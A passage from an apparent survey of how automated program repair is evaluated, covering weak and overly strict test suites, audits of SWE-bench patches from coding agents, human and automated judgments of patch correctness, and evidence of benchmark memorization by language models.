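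HumanEval-Java has about seven tests per problem. EvalRepair-Java raises this to 583 by adding tests from EvalPlus, an extended version of HumanEval. Its C++ counterpart, EvalRepair-C++, raises the average from seven to 590. The researchers who built both benchmarks scored CodeLlama-13B on the old and the new tests, with ten candidate patches per problem.

| | Original tests | Added tests | Problems lost |
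|---|---|---|---|
| EvalRepair-Java | 73.6% | 69.9% | 6 of 163 |
| EvalRepair-C++ | 67.7% | 58.5% | 15 of 164 |

The extra tests removed about one in 20 of the apparent Java repairs and one in seven of the C++ repairs. Individual wrong patches were probably more common, because a problem still counts as repaired if any of its ten candidates passes. The researchers also had to correct some of the benchmark's own C++ solutions, which failed the extra tests.

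If test inputs were chosen at random, a patch that is wrong on 1% of possible inputs would pass seven tests 93% of the time and 583 tests 0.3% of the time. Real test inputs aren't random, and one well-chosen input, such as 37 and 600 for candidate D, can expose an error that hundreds of inputs resembling one another miss.

Better tests expose wrong patches, but they don't necessarily help a system find correct ones. Qi and colleagues repaired the faulty test scripts, added tests that exposed each wrong GenProg patch, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches for two bugs, all of them wrong. After the researchers added tests against these too, GenProg produced no patches. It probably couldn't generate the right fix for most of these bugs, or couldn't find it with what was in effect a random search.

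Wu and colleagues therefore separate two uses of extra tests. Running them on existing patches can only lower the number that pass. Giving them to the repair system changes its search, and because the tests take time to run, the system may find fewer correct patches before it reaches its time limit.

### Patches by coding agents

Coding agents are programs in which a language model explores a project, edits its files and runs commands on its own. They are usually tested on SWE-bench, which Martinez and Franch (2026) call the most popular benchmark in program repair today in *What's in a Benchmark?*. It has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. The agent receives a problem description and the project's code, but no test that exposes the bug. The developers' tests for the fix stay hidden until the agent has finished.

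Many agents write their own test from the description and use it to choose or improve a patch. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) measured how far such tests can be trusted on 449 of the tasks. They used one existing tool to write a patch for each task and another to write a test, then ran the withheld tests on the patches that had passed the generated test.

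| Model | Patches that passed the generated test | Of these, failed the withheld tests | After revising the patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 229 | 50 (21.8%) | 64 of 251 (25.5%) |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 58 (33.0%) | 71 of 198 (35.9%) |

Patches that passed the generated test were still more likely to solve the task. Claude's patches solved about half of the 449 tasks overall, but 78% of the tasks where they passed the generated test. Both models are now several generations old, so current agents may have different rates.

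The last column shows the results when the model received the failing generated test and its output and could revise the patch or the test up to 15 times. For Claude, 22 more patches then passed the generated test, but 14 of them failed the withheld tests. Two tasks that the original patches had solved were no longer solved, and the net gain was five tasks.

One task was to fix a display problem in Django, a framework for building websites. An administration page showed data in Python's notation, with single quotes, instead of JSON, with double quotes. The generated test checked a single valid value. The revised patch converted values to JSON and showed the placeholder used for empty fields if the conversion failed. It passed the generated test but failed the developers' test, which included a value that JSON can't represent and that the page should have shown unchanged.

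Developers' tests have gaps too. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write additional tests for two subsets of SWE-bench, Lite (300 tasks) and Verified (500 tasks), and ran them on patches that agents had submitted. Where an agent's patch and the developer patch behaved differently, two of the researchers checked whether the original tests were at fault. They found weak tests in 23 Lite tasks and 26 Verified tasks. Among the patches that had passed the original tests for those tasks, 170 of 599 in Lite and 92 of 584 in Verified were wrong.

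One of these tasks was to make seaborn, a library for drawing charts, fit a curve to data with missing values. In the developers' test, x and y had missing values in the same place. A patch from an agent built by IBM removed the missing values from each list separately and raised an error if the lists then had different lengths. It passed the test but failed when a value was missing from x alone.

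Yu and colleagues also found that SWE-bench sometimes recorded test results incorrectly, much as the harness for GenProg had ten years earlier. SWE-bench's parser extracts each test's name and outcome from the text that the tests print. Django sometimes prints the name on one line and a description and the result on the next, so in one case the parser recorded a test called "Regression for #9362", which is only a description. With a corrected parser, 64 patches in Lite and 79 in Verified that had counted as passing turned out to have failed.

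The new tests and the corrected parser overturned 176 verdicts in Lite and 169 in Verified. Although this was only about four patches per agent, or roughly one percentage point, it changed 18 of 44 ranks in Lite and 11 of 45 in Verified. An agent from Amazon had led Verified with 55.0%, ahead of devlo with 54.2%, but the two now tied at 53.6%. These counts are probably too low, since the method works only on tasks that at least one agent seemed to have solved and finds only the errors that GPT-4o's tests expose. In PatchDiff, another audit that Wu and colleagues describe, 68 of 877 passing patches failed when the researchers ran all the developers' tests.

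Extra tests can also be too strict. SWE-ABS, another attempt to strengthen the tests of Verified, inspected all 500 tasks, found that its new tests for 53 of them depended on particular behaviour of the developer patch, and revised or removed those tests.

### Why a plausible count is better evidence than a similarity score

Despite these problems, one failed valid test is enough to prove that a patch is wrong, as with candidate D on 37 and 600. Low similarity scores can't prove this. Candidate C has the lowest BLEU score of the four candidates for `gcd`, but it is the only one that works.

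For the same reason, the number of bugs with a plausible patch is an upper limit on the number that the tested candidates correctly fixed, provided that the tests are valid and the harness reports their results correctly. Exact match gives a lower limit if the developer patches are correct, so the true number lies between the two. The limits can be far apart, for example when a suite has few tests. An average BLEU score gives neither limit. On the students' Python programs described earlier, the method with the highest BLEU score repaired none of the programs and the one with the lowest repaired all of them.

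Researchers can also correct a published count of plausible patches. When someone finds an input that exposes an overfitting patch, they can add it to the test suite and rerun all the old patches, as Yu and colleagues did for the agents on SWE-bench.

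## Correct patches: who decides, and by what standard

In most repair studies, a person decides whether each plausible patch is correct by comparing it with the developer patch.

According to Liu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *A critical review on the evaluation of automated program repair systems*, researchers at first counted the bugs with a plausible patch. After Qi and colleagues and one other team showed in 2015 that many of these patches were wrong, researchers began to count only bugs with a correct patch. They defined a correct patch as one semantically equivalent to the developers', meaning that the two programs behave the same way even if their code differs. This count is now the usual way to rank repair systems.

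### The developer patch as the standard

Under the rule, a plausible patch is correct if its text is identical to the developer patch, apart from formatting and comments, or if the person checking it judges the two equivalent. Yang and colleagues applied this rule to PraPR's 1,988 plausible patches. Three people with at least three years' experience in Java compared each patch with the developer patch, using a written list of rules for recognising equivalent code. They labelled a patch overfitting, and so wrong, if it met neither condition.

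Showing that two programs are equivalent is much harder than showing that they differ. To reject candidate D for `gcd`, a judge needs only one pair of numbers, such as 37 and 600. To accept candidate C, the judge needs an argument that covers every pair, such as that its loop goes through the same values as the developers' recursion. A judge who accepts a patch only because they can't think of a counterexample may be accepting a wrong one.

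The rule again uses the developer patch as the reference, but it compares behaviour instead of text, so candidate C gets full credit. Using this reference is harmless when the requirement allows only one result for each valid input. For example, two numbers have only one greatest common divisor, so every correct `gcd` must agree with the developers' version on every valid pair.

The rule can go wrong when the requirement allows more than one correct answer. Suppose a function has to return any position at which a given number occurs in a sorted list. In the list 4, 7, 7, 9, the number 7 occurs in the second and third positions, so either answer is correct. If the developers' version returns the third position, a patch that returns the second is correct but not equivalent to it.

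The same problem arises with inputs that the function was never meant to handle. ChatGPT's fix for `gcd`, which checks whether `a` is 0, always returns the same result as the developer patch on non-negative numbers. But for −3 and 3, the developer patch returns 3 and ChatGPT's version returns −3. The requirement covers only non-negative numbers, so this difference is not a fault.

The developer patch may itself be wrong or include changes unrelated to the bug. A patch that is not equivalent to it may therefore still be correct, although any patch equivalent to a correct developer patch is correct. Exact match has the same limitation and rejects many more correct patches.

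### How far people agree

Le, Bao and colleagues (2018), in *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment*, tested how consistently people apply the rule. They recruited 35 professional developers, most from two large software companies, to judge 189 patches from eight repair systems, with five developers per patch. The judges saw the source code, the failing tests and the developer patch, and were asked whether the generated patch was semantically equivalent to the developer's. They could also answer that they did not know.

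All five developers gave the same verdict on 118 patches (62%), calling 95 wrong and 23 correct. If "don't know" answers are left out, they agreed on 155 patches, and a majority gave the same verdict on 187. Their average kappa, which measures agreement between two judges beyond chance, was 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Some disagreements were probably oversights. The researchers wrote to 11 developers who had voted against the majority and asked them to look at the patch again, without saying why. Of the eight who replied, five switched to the majority's verdict.

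The makers of repair systems had already labelled the same patches. The table compares their labels with the developers' majority verdicts.

| Developers' majority verdict | Makers: correct | Makers: wrong | Makers: undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 33 | 2 | 0 |
| Wrong | 10 | 133 | 9 |

The two sets of labels agree on 89% of the patches, which Le and colleagues consider fairly reliable. But most of the patches were obviously wrong, so they were easy to agree on, and repair papers report the number of correct patches. The makers counted 43 correct patches, and the developers rejected 10 of them. The developers accepted only two patches that the makers had rejected, so the makers' errors mostly inflated their count.

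A majority can also be wrong. Three repair systems, Arja, DeepRepair and jGenProg, produced the same patch for bug 3 of JFreeChart, in which a copied series of data points keeps an outdated minimum and maximum. Arja's makers called the patch correct, DeepRepair's called it overfitting, and jGenProg's could not decide. The professional developers in the study by Le and colleagues called it wrong. Ye, Martinez and Monperrus then discussed the patch by email with the makers of DeepRepair and jGenProg, who agreed that it was correct (*Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale*, 2019).

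### Running a patch against the developers' version

The same three researchers tested whether a computer could check these labels. Their method, random testing with ground truth (RGT), is a form of differential testing. The tools EvoSuite and Randoop generate tests for the developers' fixed version and record its behavior as the expected result. If a plausible patch fails any of these tests, RGT labels it overfitting.

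They collected 638 plausible patches for Defects4J bugs from 14 repair systems and ran them on about 4.5 million generated tests.

| Makers' label | Patches | Patches that failed a generated test |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | 381 | 274 |
| Correct, with the same text as the developer patch | 160 | 0 |
| Correct, judged equivalent by hand | 97 | 16 |

Ten of the 16 patches in the last row were wrong, and their makers confirmed it. People had therefore misjudged at least one in ten of the patches they had called equivalent without a textual match. Two of the ten came from CapGen, for a bug in Commons Lang. The developers had fixed the bug by inserting `next(pos);` inside an `if` block. CapGen inserted the same statement one line earlier in one patch and two lines earlier in the other, so it always ran. Both patches made the program run out of memory on some inputs, which is hard to foresee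 by reading the code.

The other six were false alarms:

- In one case, a generated test set an accuracy limit to about −1,397, although a negative limit makes no sense.
- Two patches for the same bug reported the right error, but from a different function.
- One patch calculated a logarithm that the developers' version looked up in a table, and the results differed in the fifteenth decimal place.
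- In the last two cases, the developers' version mishandled an invalid input. One of these patches could be considered better than the developers', because it reports an invalid value that theirs silently accepts.

The researchers report a false alarm rate of 2.3% for RGT, or 6 of the 257 patches labelled correct. This makes RGT look safer than it is, because it could not reject the 160 patches identical to the developers'. Of the 87 patches that differed in text and were in fact correct, RGT rejected 6, or 7%.

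A patch that passes all the generated tests may still be wrong. RGT exposed 72% of the patches labelled overfitting, but only 9 of the 37 for the Closure compiler, where the generated tests covered less of the code. Some of the 107 patches it missed may be correct but mislabelled, like the one for JFreeChart.

The number of overfitting patches exposed depends heavily on the test generator. EvoSuite exposed 248, while Randoop exposed 118. Le and colleagues had used Randoop and another tool, DiffTGen, on their 189 patches. Together, the tools exposed 51 of the 152 patches that the developers had judged wrong, or about a third.

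### Checks that need no developer patch

A programmer with a new bug has no developer patch to compare with. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair*, therefore compared the patched program with the faulty one. They reasoned that a correct patch should hardly change the program's behavior on tests that already passed, but clearly change it on tests that failed. They called this principle PATCH-SIM, and other researchers use the name for the whole method.

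The method records which statements a program executes during a test, and in what order. It compares two such sequences, s and t, by their longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest sequence that can be made from both by deleting statements:

distance(s, t) = 1 − (length of the LCS) / (length of the longer sequence)

The method measures the distance between each test's runs before and after the patch. The distance is 0 if the two runs execute the same statements in the same order, and 1 if they share no statements. The method rejects the patch if the distance is 0.25 or more on any passing test, or if the largest distance on a passing test is at least the average distance on the failing tests.

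Randoop supplies additional inputs, but without a reference their correct outputs are unknown. The method therefore runs each new input on the faulty program, finds the known test whose run is most similar, and treats the input as passing or failing according to that test's result.

On 139 patches for Defects4J bugs, the method removed 62 of the 110 wrong patches and kept all 29 correct ones. The original tests alone were enough to remove 54, so the additional inputs accounted for only eight. Xiong and colleagues also tried to separate right from wrong patches by counting how many syntax tree nodes each patch changed. Removing as many wrong patches by this count would also have removed at least two thirds of the correct ones.

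The method kept all 29 correct patches, but one that rejects one correct patch in ten would do the same about 5% of the time. When the researchers tried the method on 194 developer patches, it rejected 16, or 8%. Six of these substantially changed the program's behaviour in passing tests. The other ten left the behaviour almost the same but made the program execute different statements, for example by calling another method that does the same job.

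For example, suppose again that the suite for `gcd` has only two tests: gcd(17, 0) = 17, which the faulty program passes, and gcd(13, 13) = 13, which it fails.

| | Distance on the passing test | Distance on the failing test | Verdict | Computes the gcd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer patch | 0 | almost 1 | correct | yes |
| Candidate C (loop) | at least 0.5 | almost 1 | wrong | yes |
| Candidate D (`return b`) | 0 | almost 1 | correct | no |

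For 17 and 0, the faulty program executes two statements, the check on b and `return a`. Candidates A to D all return 17, but C replaces the check with its loop condition, so it keeps at most one of the two statements. Candidate D keeps both. More inputs would not help the method reject D, because every input that shows D to be wrong also crashes the faulty program. The method would treat such an input as a failing test, on which a large change is a good sign. In a larger program, the unchanged statements around the function would reduce C's distance.

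PATCH-SIM needs no developer patch because it uses the faulty program as its reference, and it favours patches that leave most of the program's execution unchanged. This suited the repair systems of the time, which made small edits. Yang and colleagues later found that methods that run the program still generally worked on PraPR's patches, but did much worse on more complicated changes. They also found that correct patches were no longer more similar to the faulty code than plausible but wrong ones, which undercut an assumption behind some earlier methods.

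### Language models as judges

Another approach is to have a trained model predict whether a patch is correct without running it. *Predicting Patch Correctness Based on the Similarity of Failing Test Cases* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses neural networks, including the language model BERT, to turn tests and patches into lists of numbers in order to compare them. Its system, BATS, looks for past bugs whose failing tests resemble those of the new bug, and accepts a patch that resembles the fixes for those bugs.

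BATS had an AUC between 0.56 and 0.72 on plausible patches from 32 repair tools and from developers. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct patch scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would give 0.5. BATS works only when there are similar past bugs, and it is itself a similarity metric that uses fixes for other bugs as references.

Yang and colleagues found that predictors trained on labelled patches tended to do worse on patches from a new dataset. They saw more promise in measuring how predictable the patched code is to a language model, on the assumption that correct code looks more natural. This method did substantially better than older ones that also judge a patch without running it.

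More recently, *A Single Patch Is Not Enough* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested much stronger models on a related task, choosing the best of several patches for the same bug. The study used the patches that six coding agents had submitted for the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Between them, the agents had solved 443 of the tasks, and the best single agent had solved 396. The study compared several ways of picking one patch per task, including asking the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro to choose.

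Their own method, PatchFusion, uses no language model and runs no tests. It finds the files and edits that the agents' patches share, picks a representative patch, and can combine edits that recur in several patches. PatchFusion solved 426 tasks, more than any method that used a language model or test results to choose, and took about three milliseconds per task. This suggests that agreement between several attempts is a better basis for choosing a patch than a language model's assessment.

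The experiment has two limits as evidence about judges. Choosing the best of six patches is easier than deciding whether a single patch is correct, since a judge can choose well without knowing whether any of them is correct. The researchers also counted a task as solved if the patch passed the benchmark's tests, so a judge would have lost a point for correctly rejecting an overfitting patch.

Language models have been more useful for finding evidence about whether a patch is correct than for judging correctness directly. When a model suggests an input on which two patches differ, running both on that input shows whether they do, so the model's mistakes do less harm.

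### Behavioural differences in repository-level repair

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) introduces PatchDiff, a tool that gives GPT-4o mini the developer patch, an agent's patch and the code around them, and asks for a test that one patch passes and the other fails. PatchDiff runs each test 20 times on both patched versions of the code to rule out tests with unstable results.

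The researchers applied PatchDiff to 877 plausible patches that three coding agents had produced for SWE-bench Verified. Of these, 68 failed when the researchers ran all the developers' tests, whereas SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed along with the fix. PatchDiff found that 260 of the 877 patches (30%) behaved differently from the developers' own.

The table shows how the share of tasks that each agent solved depends on the standard.

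| Agent | Passes SWE-bench's tests | Also passes all the developers' tests | Passes SWE-bench's tests, with no difference found by PatchDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 62.2% | 57.0% | 44.0% |
| LearnByInteract | 60.2% | 55.6% | 40.8% |
| OpenHands | 53.0% | 49.2% | 38.6% |

The last column would be the right score only if every difference were a fault. To find out how many were faults, the researchers examined 77 of the 260 patches by hand, using the problem description, the tests and both versions of the code. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51.

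Half of the 22 wrong patches fixed the reported problem but broke something else. One was for a bug in SymPy, a mathematics library. In a certain mode, creating a point with ordinary coordinates failed with an error saying that imaginary coordinates are not permitted. CodeStory's patch fixed this by switching off the check in that mode, but the library then accepted points with imaginary coordinates too. PatchDiff exposed this with a test that creates such a point and expects an error.

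In two of the four correct cases, the difference came from an unrelated change in the developer patch. In the other two, the test used an input for which the program's behaviour is undefined, such as −3 for `gcd`.

The 51 undecided cases are the most informative, because the researchers had all the available material and still could not tell whether the patch was correct. In one, Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, crashed when users tried to save a figure with Python's `pickle` tool, because `pickle` cannot save the figure's canvas. CodeStory's patch leaves the canvas out and sets it to an empty value when the figure is loaded. With the developers' patch, the canvas is still accessible after loading. The only requirement in the problem description is that the crash stop, so it is unclear whether the canvas must also be accessible.

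Wang, Pradel and Liu estimate that 11% of the 877 patches are wrong. They assume that the sample is representative and add the patches outside the 260 that failed the wider tests. The estimate counts only patches that are certainly wrong, and would rise to 31% if all the undecided patches were wrong too. The range is wide mostly because of the problem descriptions, so a larger sample or more careful judges would hardly narrow it.

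Wu and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep uncertain verdicts as a separate category and record how they reached each label. Forcing every patch into one of two categories hides the uncertainty. The 51 undecided patches would all count as wrong under the rule Yang and colleagues used, because they are not equivalent to the developers' patches.

### Tests that reject valid fixes

Tests have the same problem, since some require details of the developer patch that the problem description never mentions, such as the name of a new function.

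According to Wang, Pradel and Liu, OpenAI hired 93 developers to go through SWE-bench tasks and filter out those whose tests were too specific or unrelated to the problem. The result was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks.

New tests can bring the problem back. The tests that SWE-ABS added did so for 53 of these 500 tasks. Any method that takes its expected results from the developers' version has this risk, because it cannot separate required behaviour from behaviour the developers happened to choose.

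For `gcd`, a generator could easily produce the test gcd(−3, 3) = 3, which the developer patch passes and ChatGPT's correct fix fails. The requirement doesn't specify the result for this input, so the test measures only whether a patch behaves like the developers'. It works like a similarity metric that compares behaviour instead of text, and a single such difference is enough to fail a patch.

Weak tests overstate the number of repaired bugs, and tests tied to the developer patch understate it. If a benchmark has both faults, its score may be close to the true number by accident, even though it counts the wrong patches as correct.

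Adding generated tests to a suite reduces the number of incorrect patches accepted but can increase the number of correct patches rejected. When a new test rejects a patch, someone therefore has to check whether the test's expected result follows from the requirement. In the RGT study, that meant examining 16 patches instead of 257. A person had to recognise that the accuracy limit could not be negative.

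## What a benchmark score shows when the fixes are public

Checking a patch can show that it is correct, but not how the system produced it. A language model may have worked out the fix, or it may have repeated the developers' fix from its training data. The bugs and fixes in Defects4J and QuixBugs have been online together for years, so a high score may partly reflect memorization. Training exposure, also called data leakage or contamination, is the presence of a benchmark's bugs or fixes in a model's training data.

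### How the fixes reach the training data

Code models are trained on large collections of public code. Jiang and colleagues checked two collections used to train early models. CodeSearchNet, a set of functions from open-source projects, included four of the Defects4J projects. The GitHub data in BigQuery, Google's database service, included the whole Defects4J repository. The QuixBugs repository contains both the faulty and the corrected programs, so a model trained on it has both versions in its training data.

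HumanEval-Java did not have this problem when it was released in 2023, because Jiang and colleagues had inserted the bugs themselves. Rabbi and Yang (2026) chose it for *HEJ-Robust* partly because they thought leakage was less likely. That was reasonable for the five models they tested, which Jiang and colleagues had fine-tuned for the study that introduced the benchmark. It would not be reasonable for a model from 2026, because the benchmark has been public since 2023.

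A model may have seen a benchmark's fixes even if the benchmark's repository was left out of its training data. De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, point out that people copy fixes and tests into blogs, papers and other repositories, which are often included in training data.

### What a recalled patch scores

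Suppose that one system repairs `gcd` by recalling the developer patch, and another works out the loop (candidate C) for itself.

| | Recalled developer patch | Loop, worked out independently |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 | 0 |
| BLEU | 100 | 39.6 |
| CodeBLEU, equal weights | 100 | 67.4 |
| QuixBugs tests passed | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Judged correct | yes | yes |

The recalled patch gets full marks on every measure because it is correct, so better measures would not remove the problem. The similarity metrics make the problem worse because they score a recalled patch above an equally good original one, while tests and human judges treat the two alike.

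A simple model shows how much recall can add to a score. Suppose that a system recalls the fixes for a share m of the bugs and repairs a share s of the others on its own:

score = m + (1 − m) × s

If a model recalls 20% of a benchmark's fixes and repairs 25% of the remaining bugs, it scores 40%. On new bugs of the same difficulty, it would score only 25%. The 40% score alone doesn't show how much came from memory.

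### Measuring exposure

Few companies publish their training data, so researchers look for indirect signs that a model was trained on a benchmark. In *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?*, Ramos, Canelas and colleagues (2024) used three such signs.

They first checked whether the benchmarks' projects appear in The Stack, a public collection of source code on which several models have trained. It contains 80% of the Defects4J repositories and, depending on the version, 39% to 61% of those in GitBug-Java, a benchmark of Java bugs from 2023.

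Their next sign was the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which measures how well a model predicts a text. For a file of N tokens, the average is

NLL = −(1/N) × [ln P(x₁) + ln P(x₂ | x₁) + … + ln P(x_N | x₁, …, x_N₋₁)]

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would have an NLL of 0. An average of 0.15 means that the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 86%, and an average of 0.85 means about 43%.

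The third sign was 5-gram accuracy. The researchers gave the model the beginning of a file and checked whether the next five tokens it wrote exactly matched the file.

They calculated both scores on the developers' fixed files and, for comparison, on files from 2024 projects that were probably not in the models' training data.

| Model | NLL, Defects4J | NLL, GitBug-Java | NLL, new Java projects | 5-gram accuracy, Defects4J | 5-gram accuracy, new Java projects |
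|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen (6 billion parameters) | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 82% | 48% |
| CodeLlama (7 billion) | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 64% | 53% |
| Gemma 2 (27 billion) | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 64% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 0.68 | 0.79 | 1.08 | 44% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | 0.53 | 0.67 | 1.03 | 51% | 41% |

Only numbers in the same row are directly comparable, because models from different families divide text into tokens differently. Every model in the table predicts the Defects4J files best, and the difference is largest for CodeGen. For bug 39 of Commons Lang, CodeGen received the first lines of a function and wrote the next 12 lines exactly as in the fixed file, including the comments.

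Ramos and colleagues found less evidence of memorisation in the Llama 3.1 models, which they attribute to the models' much larger training data. But across all the models tested, those with more parameters and more training data predicted the files better. The larger Llama also had a wider gap in 5-gram accuracy between Defects4J and new code than the smaller one.

Both scores cover whole files, so they depend almost entirely on code that the fix left unchanged, as BLEU does on a whole method. Ramos and colleagues acknowledge that a model that had seen only the faulty version of a file would score well too. The new projects may also be harder to predict for reasons unrelated to memorization, such as an unusual coding style.

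A low score doesn't rule out exposure either. In one file, Llama 3.1 wrote the expected code but put a line break after an opening bracket, so the five tokens did not match. Computing the scores also requires a model's probabilities, which companies usually don't provide for closed models, so Ramos and colleagues tested only open ones.

### Changing the code and keeping the bug

Researchers can also rewrite the faulty program so that it looks different but behaves the same. In `gcd`, for example, they could rename `a` and `b` to `x` and `y` and leave the arguments in the wrong order. A system that understands the program should still be able to repair it, but one that depends on having seen the original text might not.

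Rabbi and Yang applied eight such changes to HumanEval-Java and produced 1,450 altered programs. They then ran five fine-tuned versions of PLBART and CodeT5, with ten candidate fixes per bug, and counted a bug as repaired if any candidate passed the tests.

The published pass rates are too low. For instance, one model is reported to have repaired 14.53% of 100 bugs, which is impossible with a whole number of bugs. The figure matches 17 repaired bugs divided by 117, the total plus the repaired bugs, instead of by 100. The table gives the number of repairs this formula implies, summed over the five models.

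| Change to the faulty program | Repairs before | Repairs after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a local variable | 133 | 54 | −59% |
| Add a try-catch block (code that handles errors) | 159 | 109 | −31% |
| Swap the two sides of `==` or `!=` | 786 | 693 | −12% |
| Turn a `for` loop into a `while` loop, or the reverse | 227 | 203 | −11% |
| Rename the method | 224 | 208 | −7% |
| Add a line that prints a message | 240 | 228 | −5% |
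| Rename a parameter | 228 | 226 | −1% |

The table omits the eighth change, which reverses true and false, because it applied to only seven bugs. Only one change cut the number of repairs by more than half, although the paper's abstract says several did.

These drops can't come from memory of the benchmark, because the bugs did not exist when the models were trained. They show that the models are sensitive to details that don't matter, such as the name of a variable, so a drop after rewriting doesn't prove that a model has seen the benchmark. CodeBLEU barely changed. When local variables were renamed, the smallest PLBART model repaired 7 bugs instead of 17, but its CodeBLEU fell only from 82.1 to 81.9.

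De Koning and colleagues tried to separate memory from this sensitivity by rewriting bugs from two benchmarks, Defects4J and the less exposed GitBug-Java. They prompted seven models ten times with each original bug and each rewritten one, and counted a prompt as successful if at least one patch passed the tests. On Defects4J, the success rate fell by 4.1% for GPT-4o, the least affected model, and by 16.0% for Llama 3.1, the most affected. The drops were smaller on GitBug-Java. They correlated strongly with NLL on the original code, which suggests that success rates fall more on code the models have memorized.

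This is better evidence of exposure than a drop on one benchmark, but some of the models may also have seen GitBug-Java's bugs in training. The bugs date from January to October 2023, and Ramos and colleagues report that the training data for three of the seven models end in 2024. Rewriting a function may also fail to prevent recall, because the prompts included a failing test and its error output, from which a model might still recognise the bug. The drops could therefore understate the effect of memory as well as overstate it.

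De Koning and colleagues note that an earlier study of rewritten Defects4J bugs attributed the drop in performance only to models' sensitivity to the changes, and did not consider that the models might have seen the original fixes in training. That study's benchmark, Defects4J-Trans, uses five kinds of change, including inserting code that never runs.

Some rewritten programs are unlike anything a programmer would write, which makes a drop in score less meaningful. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing* (Le-Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a variable renamed from `val1` to `b5saeqw1`. In that study, ten developers judged 1,178 rewritten programs based on 225 Defects4J bugs. They considered about 60% of the changes natural and 20% unnatural.

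Natural changes alone altered the outcome for 8.8% to 29.4% of the bugs, depending on the repair system. These figures include outcomes that improved, but plausible and correct patches both became significantly rarer overall. Only about half of the inputs that changed an outcome came from natural rewriting, so tests that include unnatural code make repair systems look more fragile than they would be in practice.

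### Testing on newer bugs

The most direct check is to compare scores on old and new bugs. *RepairBench* (Silva and Monperrus, 2024), a public ranking of language models, uses 484 older bugs from Defects4J and 90 newer ones from GitBug-Java. The developers had fixed each bug within a single function. Each model received the faulty function, the failing tests and their error messages. The table shows the probability that a model's first patch passes every test, and the probability that it has the same syntax tree as the developers' patch.

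| Model | Defects4J, plausible | Defects4J, same tree | GitBug-Java, plausible | GitBug-Java, same tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.5% | 12.3% | 26.1% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.1% | 8.4% | 18.8% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 30.3% | 13.0% | 16.7% | 9.6% |
| Llama 3.1 (405 billion) | 28.9% | 7.7% | 16.7% | 7.3% |

The formula above would imply that Claude recalled the fixes for about 21% of the Defects4J bugs if the two sets of bugs were equally hard and the GitBug-Java bugs completely new. But the syntax trees suggest that the bugs differ in difficulty. A model that recalls a fix usually reproduces the developers' code, so exact or near-exact match is a useful sign of recall here. Recall should therefore increase the share of plausible patches with the same syntax tree as the developers' fix. For Claude, this share is about 30% on Defects4J and 34% on GitBug-Java, and the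 other three models also have a higher share on GitBug-Java.

Other researchers have collected bugs that developers fixed after a model's training data ends. One collection, *RWB*, has 44 bugs that are new to GPT-3.5 and 29 that are new to DeepSeek-Coder, according to *Repair Ingredients Are All You Need* (2025), which introduced the repair system ReinFix. These sets are too small to tell good systems apart. *DynaFix* (2025) compared its own system with ReinFix on both, and neither difference was statistically significant. On the 44 bugs, the 95% confidence interval ranges from DynaFix trailing by 4 points to leading by 25.

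In *From Guessing to Seeing*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) present TraceRepair, a system that adds logging statements to a faulty program, records the values of variables during the failing tests, and has several instances of a language model propose and criticise patches. To test it, they built Recent-Java, a set of 21 bugs that developers fixed between September 2023 and December 2025, after the training cutoffs of GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-Coder.

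GPT-3.5 alone fixed 4 of the 21 bugs, and TraceRepair with GPT-3.5 fixed 10 (48%). DeepSeek-Coder fixed 2 alone and 6 with TraceRepair. The researchers conclude that TraceRepair reasons about programs instead of remembering fixes. Its 48% with GPT-3.5 is no lower than its rate on single-function bugs in Defects4J, which was about 40%.

But Recent-Java is probably the easier set. Its faulty methods average 22 lines, compared with 42 for the single-function bugs in Defects4J. All three of its projects are also in Defects4J, so the models may know the surrounding code. With 21 bugs, the true success rate could be from about 28% to 68%. The researchers also did not test DeepSeek-V3.2 on these bugs, although it produced their best Defects4J result.

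Su and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on 41 Java bugs created after the model's release on 1 December 2025. The bugs came from SWE-bench-Live/MultiLang, a collection of recent bugs in several programming languages. They ran ReinFix and a coding agent called RepairAgent with and without BRIEF, their system for writing and checking repair plans. The table shows correct repairs, judged by hand where the code differed from the developers'.

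| System, with DeepSeek-V3.2 | Defects4J (835 bugs) | Newer bugs (41) |
|---|---|---|
| RepairAgent | 66 (8%) | 5 (12%) |
| RepairAgent with BRIEF | 204 (24%) | 8 (20%) |
| ReinFix | 192 (23%) | 13 (32%) |
| ReinFix with BRIEF | 309 (37%) | 16 (39%) |

In three of the four rows, the success rate is higher on the newer bugs, even though 34 of those 41 bugs need changes to several lines or files. This is the best evidence that these systems don't produce most of their Defects4J repairs by recalling known fixes. For ReinFix, the formula would give a negative share of recalled fixes, which is impossible, so either the two sets differ in difficulty or the small sample is misleading.

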